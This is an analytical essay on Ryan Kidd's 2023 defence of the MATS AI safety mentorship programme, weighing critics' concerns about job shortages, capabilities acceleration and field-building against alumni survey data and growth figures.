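# Ryan Kidd's defence of the MATS training programme against "mass movement building" concerns

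## The post, the programme and the case for growth

AI safety research aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. One part of it, alignment research, studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In early 2023 the field was tiny. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the EA Forum, estimates that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Efforts to bring people, money and organisations into AI safety are called field-building, and people in the field disagree about how fast it should go.

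MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with established researchers, is one of the best known of these efforts. On 4 May 2023 its co-director, Ryan Kidd, defended it in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where much of the field debates its own direction. Kidd (2023) began with three criticisms of such programmes. Critics said that they produce more aspiring alignment researchers than the field has jobs or training places for. They also said that the programmes speed up AI itself, since some of the talent they encourage ends up in capabilities research and adds to the hype. The third criticism was that the programmes dilute the field's "epistemics", its habits of reasoning, with people whose views are naive or borrowed from someone senior. Kidd called these concerns real and important, listed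 the safeguards MATS had in place against each, and asked readers for criticism.

The concerns Kidd answers are slightly narrower than the ones he states at the top of the post. On capabilities, he responds to the claim that MATS draws people into machine learning who would otherwise have stayed out of it. On reasoning, he discusses deferential newcomers but no longer mentions naive ones. A safeguard can therefore address the narrower concern without resolving the wider one.

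The worry about capabilities also depends on where safety researchers work. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, usually employ both safety and capabilities researchers, so a person who trains for safety work can move to capabilities work without changing employer. The "mass movement" in the title means a mass of researchers. Whether AI safety should also have a popular political movement is a separate dispute. Leicht argued against one in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued for one.

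### How MATS works

MATS stands for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and in 2023 the programme was still called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It began as a pilot with five participants, including Kidd, a physicist by training. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the five came from an introductory course on AI safety and spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group, then two months on research projects. He visited the organisers in Berkeley, advised them on running the programme, and ended up helping to run the next round. The founders moved on, Christian Smith joined, and Kidd and Smith have led MATS since. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, the first full-scale cohort had 31 participants and 7 mentors, and ran for five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley.

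People apply to particular MATS streams, which are groups of scholars working under one mentor or on one research agenda, and the mentors choose among the applicants. MATS chooses the mentors with the help of a committee of experts. Kidd told Haimes that he had modelled this committee on the advisers that the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), consulted about its own grants. Haimes saw this as a warning sign because it seemed to tie the choice of mentors to the source of the money. Kidd replied that MATS had not consulted the funder about these choices for at least two and a half years, though he granted that they had discussed them more in the early days.

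In 2023 scholars spent about two months in the main phase, and some then continued into a four-month extension. MATS said it offered the extension because two months is sometimes too short to tell who is truly promising. From the winter of 2022–23 it also employed Scholar Support staff, who met scholars one to one to help them plan research and overcome obstacles. This was partly to separate support from evaluation. Scholars who depend on a mentor's good opinion may hide problems from that mentor, and they could discuss those problems with the support staff instead.

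Few participants were new to technical work. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. About a tenth were undergraduates and another tenth were postdocs, a share Kidd wanted to raise. In a reply on the EA Forum, he described the ideal applicant as someone with research experience, preferably at postgraduate level, who knew the alignment field as well as a graduate of its standard introductory course and strongly wanted to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

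MATS has since grown a good deal, and its number of mentors has risen faster than its number of scholars, whom it now calls fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for what was then its largest cohort. Compared with summer 2022, that is nearly four times as many fellows and fourteen times as many mentors, so the ratio has fallen from more than four participants per mentor to just over one. This ratio is crude, because some fellows join a research group at an organisation such as Anthropic or Redwood Research. The main phase that summer lasted twelve weeks, and some fellows could stay on for six months or more. When it invited applications for that cohort, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years. In 2026 it also moved from two cohorts a year to three. The first autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December, with a new track for founders and field-builders.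 Fellows in the cohort that starts in January 2027 will receive $6,400 a month from MATS, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. The notes to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast interview with Kidd, mention plans to grow tenfold again.

### Where the criticism came from

Kidd named no critic in the 2023 post, and a reader on LessWrong asked him for links. More than two years later, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) mentioned an "influential memo from 2022" whose author had opposed "mass movement building" because it would lower the quality of the field. He gave neither author nor title, and the memo remains unidentified; it may have circulated only in private. The only public account of its argument is this one-clause summary by Kidd, who rejects it. He probably had the memo in mind in 2023 too, since he put the same phrase in quotation marks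 in that post's title.

Other critics had raised similar worries under their own names before May 2023. In August 2021 Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, including SERI MATS scholars. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in some way. It closed them in March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, it published the internal messages in which two of its leaders, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, had explained the decision to tenants.

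Habryka reasoned that an office is only as valuable as the community it serves. He had thought this community was roughly on track but had lost confidence in it, especially after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Habryka could no longer justify work that "pretty indiscriminately" grew everything around it. In a stronger message from October 2022, before the collapse, he had written that he feared much of the field-building then under way was making the world worse. He thought talk of AI's dangers had made people keener to race towards artificial general intelligence, and that people worried about those dangers had themselves produced a very substantial part of the progress towards it. A lot of alignment research looked to him much like capabilities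 research under another name. Several promising researchers had told him that they thought more clearly away from Berkeley. Habryka added that some of this might be ordinary unhappiness at seeing his community become more professional.

Pace criticised MATS by name. Many scholars had come to the offices for two and a half months, and he thought Lightcone had invested too much in them for how well it knew them and how much of its way of thinking it had passed on. He would have preferred a four-day workshop first, then a longer investment in a smaller number of the best scholars. He also reported that one interviewee often could not tell whether newcomers who asked about research were curious about it or trying to learn what the community rewarded.

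Between them, the two men raised the worries about capabilities and about reasoning. Neither said there were too few jobs, so Kidd presumably heard that complaint elsewhere.

On 27 March 2023 Slattery (2023), in *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, asked EA Forum readers to comment on his plans for building the AI safety movement. Yonatan Cale answered that some people thought such work did net harm, cited the Lightcone closure, and warned especially against measuring success by headcount. Slattery took the concern seriously but guessed that Habryka and Pace were thinking of "largely unsupervised recruitment". If he was right, most of the criticism should not apply to a selective programme with a mentor for every scholar. But Pace had objected to just such a programme because of how it selected scholars.

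### Kidd's argument for growing

Three days after the defence, Kidd made the positive case in a short memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023). The memo presents the case as three "cruxes", this community's word for the points a disagreement depends on.

Kidd argued that more alignment research should run in parallel, with teams pursuing different agendas. His main reason was short timelines (the expectation that dangerously capable AI will arrive soon), which might leave the existing teams too little time to work through the problem step by step. He also wanted agendas that would fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten agendas has a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the probability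 is still 10%, however many people join. The argument therefore supports growth only to the extent that newcomers bring different ideas, which critics of deference doubt.

Kidd had further reasons for running research in parallel. The field had no settled paradigm and needed more plans, particularly for the worst case. New funders were arriving who would want technically competent people to lead organisations, and they might back worse candidates if the field had no good ones. Kidd also thought existing organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research loses its focus, so a larger field would need more organisations.

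Kidd therefore argued that the field was held back by a shortage of research leads, the people who can set an agenda and run a team. Contributors and engineers seemed to him easier to train or hire. Bootcamps could train many of them using machine learning tutors, who are plentiful, without taking up the time of scarce alignment researchers. Another lead makes a new project possible, whereas another engineer helps an existing one finish sooner. Leads also need judgement that is hard to check. Alignment has few clear tests of success, much of the work that is ready to start could serve capabilities as well as safety, and a new type of AI system can make an agenda obsolete. A lead has to think through which danger the research addresses and how it would help.

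The evidence for this shortage was a handful of cases. Redwood Research had shrunk, in part because it could not find or train more research managers. Few alignment organisations had appeared despite enormous interest. Anthropic was hiring heavily and its safety teams were still small. The most striking case was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, which had long frozen hiring but took on five people as soon as a researcher named Vivek, a MATS alumnus, joined. This shows that one capable lead can open places for others, but it is a single example, and it involves an alumnus of the programme that had the most to gain from it.

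The remaining crux is how to develop more such leads. Kidd's answer was good mentorship inside an academic cohort. A mentor gives quick feedback, steers the scholar away from predictable errors and passes on unwritten knowledge. Within the cohort, scholars can play "builder" and "breaker", with one proposing a plan and the other attacking it, and people who are good at theory, experiments or explanation can team up. This is plausible, and it closely describes MATS. But Kidd called mentorship with a cohort the *best* way to develop leads, and the memo doesn't compare it with a doctorate, a job at a lab or several years of independent work. His later account of what MATS produces doesn't quite fit the aim of developing leads. In November 2025 he wrote that MATS was getting steadily better at placing researchers, "predominantly as 'Iterators'", his term for people who advance an agenda by experiment.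 Some of them may go on to lead teams, and he put the share of alumni who had founded something at about 10%.

Kidd's case for growth depends heavily on short timelines, as he acknowledged. In a reply under the EA Forum version of his defence, he wrote that MATS had tried since summer 2022 to run the field's research in parallel as far as was prudent, given the mentors and talent available. If timelines were longer, he wrote, "more careful serial research seems prudent", because rapid growth is risky for the reasons his critics gave. He added that recent events had hardly changed the views of MATS's managers, who already expected short timelines. This is a large concession, because it treats the harms as real but worth accepting when time is short. A reader who expects powerful AI to be decades away could accept every safeguard in the post and still want MATS to grow more slowly.

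Short timelines do not settle the matter in Kidd's favour, though. Habryka thought that more time would considerably improve humanity's chances of survival, and that his own community had helped to use that time up. Kidd assumes that MATS has little effect on the deadline, whereas Habryka thought it depended partly on what field-builders do. If Habryka is right, growth that draws more people into the AI race worsens the shortage of time that Kidd gives as a reason for growing.

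## Whether there are enough jobs for the people trained

Kidd's 2023 post first presents the complaint about jobs as a claim that the whole field has too few places. In the heading above its reply, MATS restates it as a lack of jobs or funding for all its *alumni* to "get hired/otherwise contribute to alignment". The restated complaint is narrower because it covers only one programme and allows for contributions other than a job.

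A programme can place all its graduates without easing a shortage of jobs. Suppose 200 qualified people want 50 jobs. If a programme trains 50 of them and they take every job, 150 people are left without one, as many as there would have been without the programme. If the programme also attracted new people to the field, more than 150 are left without one. High placement rates therefore don't answer the original complaint unless the programme also increases the number of jobs, and one of Kidd's four replies is that MATS does.

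### Alumni who became employers

In May 2023 MATS said that three teams started by its alumni were hiring: Vivek's group at MIRI, Leap Labs and Apollo Research. Alumni were also planning a hub in Paris. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has done best, with 19 full-time employees according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of organisations and their staff. The same count lists MIRI's technical research as closed in 2024, after which MIRI continued as an advocacy group. The count does not include Leap Labs, but MATS still listed the company among its alumni's start-ups when recruiting for summer 2026, along with newer ones such as Timaeus and Simplex.

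Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo, told Asya Bergal that the organisation "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research agenda and found his first colleagues. Bergal, who funds field-building at Coefficient Giving, quotes him in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Hobbhahn also credited a personal grant and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital.

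The number of jobs is still modest. Apollo, Timaeus and Simplex together have 29 staff in the 2025 count, about 5% of the technical total. About a tenth of alumni are founders, so each would have to create nine jobs for alumni organisations to employ all the rest. Kidd does not credit MATS with producing all these founders, and wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that he expected most of them had already been interested in founding something.

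### New employers, more time and a broad idea of success

Kidd also predicted that rising interest in AI would bring new organisations and funders into the field, and it did. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time staff in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Of the 70 technical organisations it lists, 30 date from 2023 or later and together have about 240 staff. The largest of these, with 50 staff, is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. These totals are probably too low. A researcher at one listed centre objected that they leave out safety work at organisations that don't use the label, and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed.

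The new jobs came too late for many of the people Kidd was writing about. Four months after his post, Hobbhahn (2023) argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one counted those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He admitted that he had no solid method and was biased as a founder, but he was hiring at the time and knew MATS first-hand. He wanted at least half of its scholars to be hired straight after the programme, and wrote that "we aren't even close to that yet".

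A reply from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helps to explain the delay. Cotra wanted to spend more on AI safety but was the only person there working mainly on grants for technical research. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to train or change career, so money could reach trainees more easily than it could reach their future employers. Grantmakers are still scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 worldwide, who leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. The review also predicted that a public sale of Anthropic's shares would bring in far more money than the field was ready to manage.

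Kidd next pointed to the four-month extension, since two months can be too short to judge a researcher. Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 agreed, saying that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. But some also wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. An extension gives scholars more time to prove themselves, but it doesn't create more jobs. It has also become the normal route. Kidd wrote in November 2025 that MATS had accepted 75% of the previous cohort's scholars into an extension, which by then lasted six months.

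MATS counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work than before or gained skills that could get them an alignment job later. This is reasonable in many cases. One respondent to a later alumni survey had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College and was turning an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Another was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Kidd's standard could count both as successes. It is hard to say what would count as failure, because the standard sets no deadline for getting an alignment job and almost any graduate who stays in technical work might still qualify.

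### What the alumni surveys can show

In early and mid-2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and published the results as an alumni impact analysis. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they are misaligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first interview, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

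More than half of the alumni did not reply, and people whose careers are going well are probably more willing to fill in a survey. The true share with an alignment job or internship could be anywhere from about 23%, if none of the missing alumni had one, to about 77%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone is not enough to narrow the range. MATS had the same problem with a survey of 123 alumni in 2025. In its analysis, MATS warns that the replies come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

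Even a complete survey would lack a comparison group. MATS selects people who already have strong technical records, and some of them would have found safety jobs without it. Only 8% said MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in hiring, but people are poor judges of how their lives would otherwise have gone. One respondent thought they would probably not have entered technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

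It is also unclear whether the 29% working independently should count as having found a place. They were contributing to alignment, which is enough to answer the complaint as Kidd states it, and some independent researchers go on to found organisations. But they had no employer, and many had no secure income. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Hobbhahn called it a band-aid, since few people with families or established careers will take the risk. Even experienced people could get stuck there. Under Hobbhahn's post, a data scientist who had led a team described a year and a half of independent research and repeated rejections, and later added that the post had led to a job. Kidd has written that many proficient applicants whom MATS rejects can find nothing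 better, and gave independent research as an example of a worse option. That makes it hard to count independent research as a full success for those MATS trains. The firmest figure for jobs in 2024 is therefore 49%, including internships.

By November 2025 Kidd put the share of alumni working in AI safety at about 80%. The comparable figure from 2024 is 78% if independent researchers are counted and 49% if they are not, so how much the share has risen depends on whether the 80% includes them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that the 80% covers only people who took part before 2025. It also says that less prestigious programmes probably place a smaller share of their graduates, which matters because the original complaint was about all the programmes.

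MATS acknowledges that it does not measure its impact well enough. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes its understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst is to work out what one more fellow or mentor is worth and how fast MATS should grow, using the difference MATS makes as the standard, "not raw outcome counts". This is the right standard, but the figures MATS usually gives in public, 80% in the field and 10% founders, are raw outcome counts. MATS had also moved to three cohorts a year before it had a good answer to how fast it should grow.

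MATS could run a better test with the rankings it already has. In the summer 2026 round, mentors ranked their finalists, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. MATS could follow the careers of the last people to get offers and the first to miss out, two groups of similar ability. A large gap between the groups after a few years would be much stronger evidence that the programme helps fellows' careers than any survey of alumni. It would not show whether fellows had taken jobs from other people. That depends on whether employers hired more people in total because MATS existed.

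### A shortage of places, people or supervisors

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reported that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply mentor applications by about eleven, fellow applications by about six and working researchers by about two. Kidd concluded that training programmes and founders are the main constraints on the field.

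The rates alone don't show this, since applications can rise because more capable people are interested or because more unsuitable people are. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which would be unlikely if training places were the main shortage. Suitable applicants might be scarce, or selection might be poor. Staff at popular programmes have little time for each application, and the review suggests that they lose many promising people more or less at random.

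The same review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. A field of 1,100 people growing by a quarter each year adds about 275 jobs. The comparison is rough, because some people complete more than one fellowship, others return to their studies, and staff who leave create vacancies. But even a field three times the 2025 count would add only about 825 jobs a year at that rate. For the field as a whole, the critics' complaint looks stronger now than it did in 2023.

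Employers' accounts suggest that the main shortage is of experienced people who can supervise. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and John Teichman wrote up the results. Many talented juniors were arriving, but each senior researcher can guide only a few before the quality of supervision falls, even where there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate. This gives MATS fellows an advantage, since their mentors can vouch for them, but it doesn't create more jobs. Some large organisations, however, had people free to supervise but no permission to add staff, and frontier labs tend to move their own engineers into jobs that put safety research into products.

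The kind of researcher employers want is also changing. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues found from 31 interviews for MATS that demand was strong for experiment-minded "Iterators" and for "Amplifiers", who manage people and projects. Few organisations wanted "Connectors", who come up with new agendas, and the field seemed to be attracting too many inexperienced ones. In the later interviews employers still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. This is awkward for MATS, which Kidd says mainly places Iterators. Both studies rely on interviewees' impressions, and their forecasts could be wrong.

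Founders create jobs by starting organisations, but each new organisation also needs people who can lead research. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to Kidd that he struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that Nanda had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, and had since become one of the field's most effective mentors. This is a good argument for trying out new mentors, though it is a single case. Habryka doubted that the field needed founders to grow, since large employers such as Anthropic and DeepMind could hire many people, though he thought the results would often be bad. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that founders are scarce.

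Bergal nevertheless wants more people to build the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that if you take some time from your own research to bring an equally talented friend into the field for a whole career, you nearly double your lifetime contribution. The argument depends on how good your own research would have been and on whether people's careers are easy to influence. On the second point, Bergal cites a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. Only 2% named MATS, but the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. Bergal warns that the sample was ad hoc and that respondents knew who was asking.

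The survey sampled people who had mostly already entered the field, so it can show that programmes helped them but not how many others took the same courses and found no work. The calculation about the friend has the same gap, because it assumes that a job is available. Bergal thinks many of the people whom research organisations are only just willing to hire would do more good by founding field-building organisations or joining them early. That would free some research jobs, but the new organisations would presumably train still more people to compete for them.

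One commenter on Bergal's essay predicted that perhaps half of the people who took up AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter favoured putting less effort into recruiting beginners. Another participant had seen newcomers, including some university students, do useful work in under a year. Both could be right, and newcomers who do useful work within a year may still need supervision that no one has time to give.

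## Whether the programme feeds capabilities work and the labs

Some critics consider it a problem when trainees take jobs in capabilities research. MATS gave four responses to this concern in 2023. It argued that most scholars would have gone into machine learning anyway, and that it recruited through channels used by people already worried about AI. It also said that low pay and required background reading put off applicants who only wanted a career in the industry. Finally, it argued that even if a few scholars went into capabilities research, the good done by the rest would far outweigh the harm.

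### Who applies, and why

Mentors mostly chose technically strong people who were already involved in AI, so MATS probably added few people to machine learning as a whole. But it can still increase harm by changing what people do within the field. A doctoral student who works on image recognition does little to bring artificial general intelligence closer. If MATS teaches that student to experiment on language models and introduces them to staff at frontier labs, it may move them much nearer to the work that critics fear. MATS has also taken a larger share of people without degrees, and it is harder to say where they would otherwise have ended up. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community, with Ryan Kidd of MATS*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Kidd said that about 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree, twice the share of undergraduates in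 2023.

In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack groups, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and on the job boards of an introductory AI safety course and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It asked people who filled in its interest form for summer 2023 how they had heard of the programme, and concluded from the 381 responses that its scholars generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. The responses are useful evidence about the programme's audience, but MATS presumably never admitted most of the people who filled in the form, and the question was not about their motives.

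One LessWrong reader argued that the worry was out of date and MATS's precautions were counterproductive, because everyone now knew that AI was the best field for money, impact or status and nobody needed a safety programme to draw them in. Kidd largely agreed. He thought MATS was very unlikely to be adding to the hype, which was a large part of the reason it had just advertised on Twitter and through the channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. But he refused to relax the selection for people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, because MATS offered a fairly easy route to mentors at the big labs and could attract people without that aim. He also feared that new funders and the public might be misled by "AI safety" projects that only made AI easier to sell, and he did not want MATS to train their founders. He wrote that MATS could be less selective once the field was larger.

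After this concession, the defence depends much more on how MATS selects participants than on where it advertises. MATS has since advertised far more widely. It has sponsored podcasts and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and it advertised its summer 2026 cohort on an academic mailing list, inviting people "from a wide range of backgrounds".

The low stipend is a weaker barrier than it looks, because it deters people who compare it with another internship but not those who are thinking about the job afterwards. In 2023 it was well below the pay for an industry internship, though well above comparable academic salaries. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS reported a summer 2023 stipend of $4,800 a month and found that 30% of respondents would have come without one. For summer 2026 it offered $15,000 for twelve weeks, or about $5,400 a month. Kidd estimated in the podcast interview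 that a junior software engineer joining a frontier lab earns around $350,000 a year, nearly $30,000 a month, and said that safety staff there take no pay cut. An ambitious applicant might happily accept three months of modest pay in return for a reference from a lab researcher.

MATS has also relaxed the reading requirement. In 2023 applicants needed the knowledge taught in the introductory course and had to engage with difficult questions about AI safety. Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp had required neither. By January 2026 Kidd still recommended such a course but told The Cognitive Revolution that it was "not as required for selection". He now saw it mainly as a way to help fellows choose good projects. Some mentors still expect applicants to know the main arguments about AI deception, while for others this knowledge hardly matters. The change accompanies a wider shift towards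 selecting for technical skill, and it removes part of the safeguard that Kidd had insisted on keeping.

### The offset ratio

The last step in the defence is a number. MATS judged that one more median scholar focused on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers. It gave two reasons: most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation", and safety has more easy gains left. Call this number the offset ratio, *r*. It is the number of extra capabilities researchers whose harm cancels the benefit of one extra safety researcher. If a cohort adds *S* people to safety and *C* to capabilities, its net benefit, measured in safety researchers, is

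*S* − *C*/*r*

MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. At the pessimistic end of both ranges, *C* = 5 and *r* = 5, the harm is 5/5 = 1, equivalent to losing one safety researcher. In a cohort of 31, the size of summer 2022's, the other 26 could all work in safety, for a net benefit of 25. The benefit falls to zero only when *C* = *rS*, where the share of the cohort doing capabilities work is *r*/(*r* + 1), or 83% if *r* is 5 and 91% if *r* is 10.

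These margins are wide, but they come from assuming that MATS changed every scholar's career. A scholar who would have done the same kind of work without MATS adds nothing to *S* or *C*. Suppose MATS steered only 3 of the 31 into safety and 5 into capabilities. With *r* = 5, the net benefit is 3 − 1 = 2, which is still positive but much smaller than 25. MATS argues that its scholars were heading for machine learning anyway, which is a reason to think *C* is small but doesn't show how large *S* is.

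No one has measured *r* either. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* defended MATS by imagining 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, the ratio between the fields would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. Judging MATS by that ratio amounts to setting the offset ratio *r* at 10, because newcomers who arrived at 10:1 would leave the balance unchanged. With the 2023 estimate of 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 in alignment, the same reasoning puts *r* above 300, so the result depends heavily on who counts as a capabilities researcher. The argument also assumes that the balance between the two fields is what matters. If the main concern is how soon dangerous AI arrives, 500 more capabilities researchers bring that date closer even though the ratio improves.

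A later comment in the same thread put the break-even ratio nearer to 1:100, though its writer thought 1:10 "isn't crazy". The writer presumably works at MATS, since the comment refers to "our alumni". With *r* = 100, about 99% of alumni could do capabilities work before the net effect turned negative. The industry's growth since 2023 might justify a higher figure, since one more researcher matters less in a bigger field, but the writer gave no reason. An estimate that can rise tenfold in three years without new evidence is a weak basis for calculation. The case for MATS is more convincing if it holds even when *r* is far below 5. Whether it does depends on how many alumni do capabilities work.

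### How many alumni do capabilities work

The lowest published figure comes from the 2024 survey, in which 1.4% of respondents, one person out of 72, worked or interned on capabilities. The survey report describes three such people, but two of them replied too late to be included in the statistics. Adding those two would raise the share to 3 out of 74, or about 4%, though it would be unfair to add late replies only when they are unfavourable. An earlier version of the report listed two more people, but MATS explained in an erratum that they had finished the programme too late to fall within the survey's scope.

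We learn more from the job descriptions than from the percentage. One of the three was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, and another worked there on "alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities, so these two had very different jobs from the image-generation researcher MATS had in mind when it set *r* at 5 to 10. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work.

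In November 2025, in the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni did capabilities work at frontier labs. According to the comment that mentioned "our alumni", MATS's career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that implies about 10% work in capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate.

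Much of the gap may come from definitions. Kidd was counting only frontier labs, whereas a capabilities role could be at any company, including a start-up that builds products on someone else's model. The ratio also covers people who are *employed*, which may leave out independent researchers and students. If so, fewer than 80% of alumni are counted as working in safety and fewer than 10% as working in capabilities. This cannot explain the difference from the survey, because the survey still has 35 people in safety for each one in capabilities when independent researchers are left out. The survey's low response rate may explain part of that difference, since people who have left safety work have little reason to reply. Alumni may also have moved into capabilities since 2024.

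Even the figure of eight safety alumni for each one in capabilities favours MATS. The balance turns negative only if the average capabilities alumnus does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety alumnus does good. MATS's lower ratio, *r* = 5, puts that harm at one fifth of the good, so this estimate of harm would have to be too low by a factor of more than 40. The calculation assumes that MATS caused all of its alumni's career choices. If half of the safety alumni would have done safety work without MATS, but none of the capabilities alumni would have gone into capabilities without it, the threshold drops from eight times to four.

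### What could still turn the balance

The comparison has to use averages, but MATS's estimate is about medians. Suppose that out of 100 alumni, 80 do safety work worth one unit each and 10 do capabilities work. Nine of the ten do 0.2 units of harm each, as MATS's estimate implies, but the tenth makes a discovery that does 100 units of harm. The total harm is then 101.8 units, which exceeds the 80 units of good, while the median harm is still 0.2. An exceptional safety researcher could just as easily add enough good to outweigh the harm. Nobody can predict such outliers well, and counting job titles provides almost no information about them.

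The calculation also counts safety work as doing no harm to safety, which Kidd himself doubts. In January 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compared capabilities research to a plane's engine and safety research to its steering. Once people can trust a plane to land where they want, more of them board it and want it to go faster.

His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people want, but it also made them far more useful. It helped produce ChatGPT and the rush of money and talent that followed. Kidd was "on the fence, 50-50" about whether this work had been needlessly harmful. He thought somebody else would soon have had the idea. He also doubted that a delay of a year or two would have achieved much, because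 the safety field was small then. Some of the field's best later research, he pointed out, needed more capable models. The only way he could imagine to do safety research without helping capabilities was in a secret laboratory with enormous resources and a perfectly loyal staff.

To allow for this, let *h* be the harm that an average safety researcher does by speeding up AI, as a share of the good they do. The net benefit becomes

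*S*(1 − *h*) − *C*/*r*

If *h* is 0.5, MATS does half as much good as it appears to. If *h* is above 1, MATS does harm even if none of its alumni take capabilities jobs, and training more people makes things worse. A critic in the thread under Bergal's essay came close to saying this, arguing that alignment methods that work on today's models but fail on much more powerful ones might speed up capabilities without making the final outcome any safer. The critic no longer believed an extreme version of this argument but still thought that such work might be "primarily made of backfire". The value of *h* must vary widely between research agendas, which makes MATS's choice of mentors at least as important as where its alumni end up.

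### Safety staff for the labs

The labs benefit from MATS even when its alumni take safety jobs. Kidd said 22% of alumni work on safety at for-profit companies, or 27% of the alumni in the field. Those companies include start-ups, so the share at frontier labs is lower. But MATS has close ties to those labs. It recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year.

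Habryka thinks this supply of talent does damage. In his replies to *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argued that growing the field mostly means "shoveling talent into" the frontier labs, where people come under pressure to understate how hard alignment is and how dangerous AI could be. He doubted that their research made up for this. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to him about as aligned as anything Anthropic was making, so he asked what the applied safety work had achieved. He conceded that safety researchers had produced evidence about how hard the problem is, but thought that researchers inside the labs had undone much of that progress.

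Kidd called the labs' growth bad for the world but thought it would be worse if safety staff failed to keep up. In his view, safety researchers are trying to lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a model safe, so that companies have less reason to avoid it. He rejected the idea that Anthropic's safety work has no value and wanted more people doing such work both there and on Kimi. His argument is strongest for research that needs a lab's own models or has to change how a lab trains them. It doesn't cover every case, since Kidd later told The Cognitive Revolution that plenty of excellent interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs no access to the newest systems.

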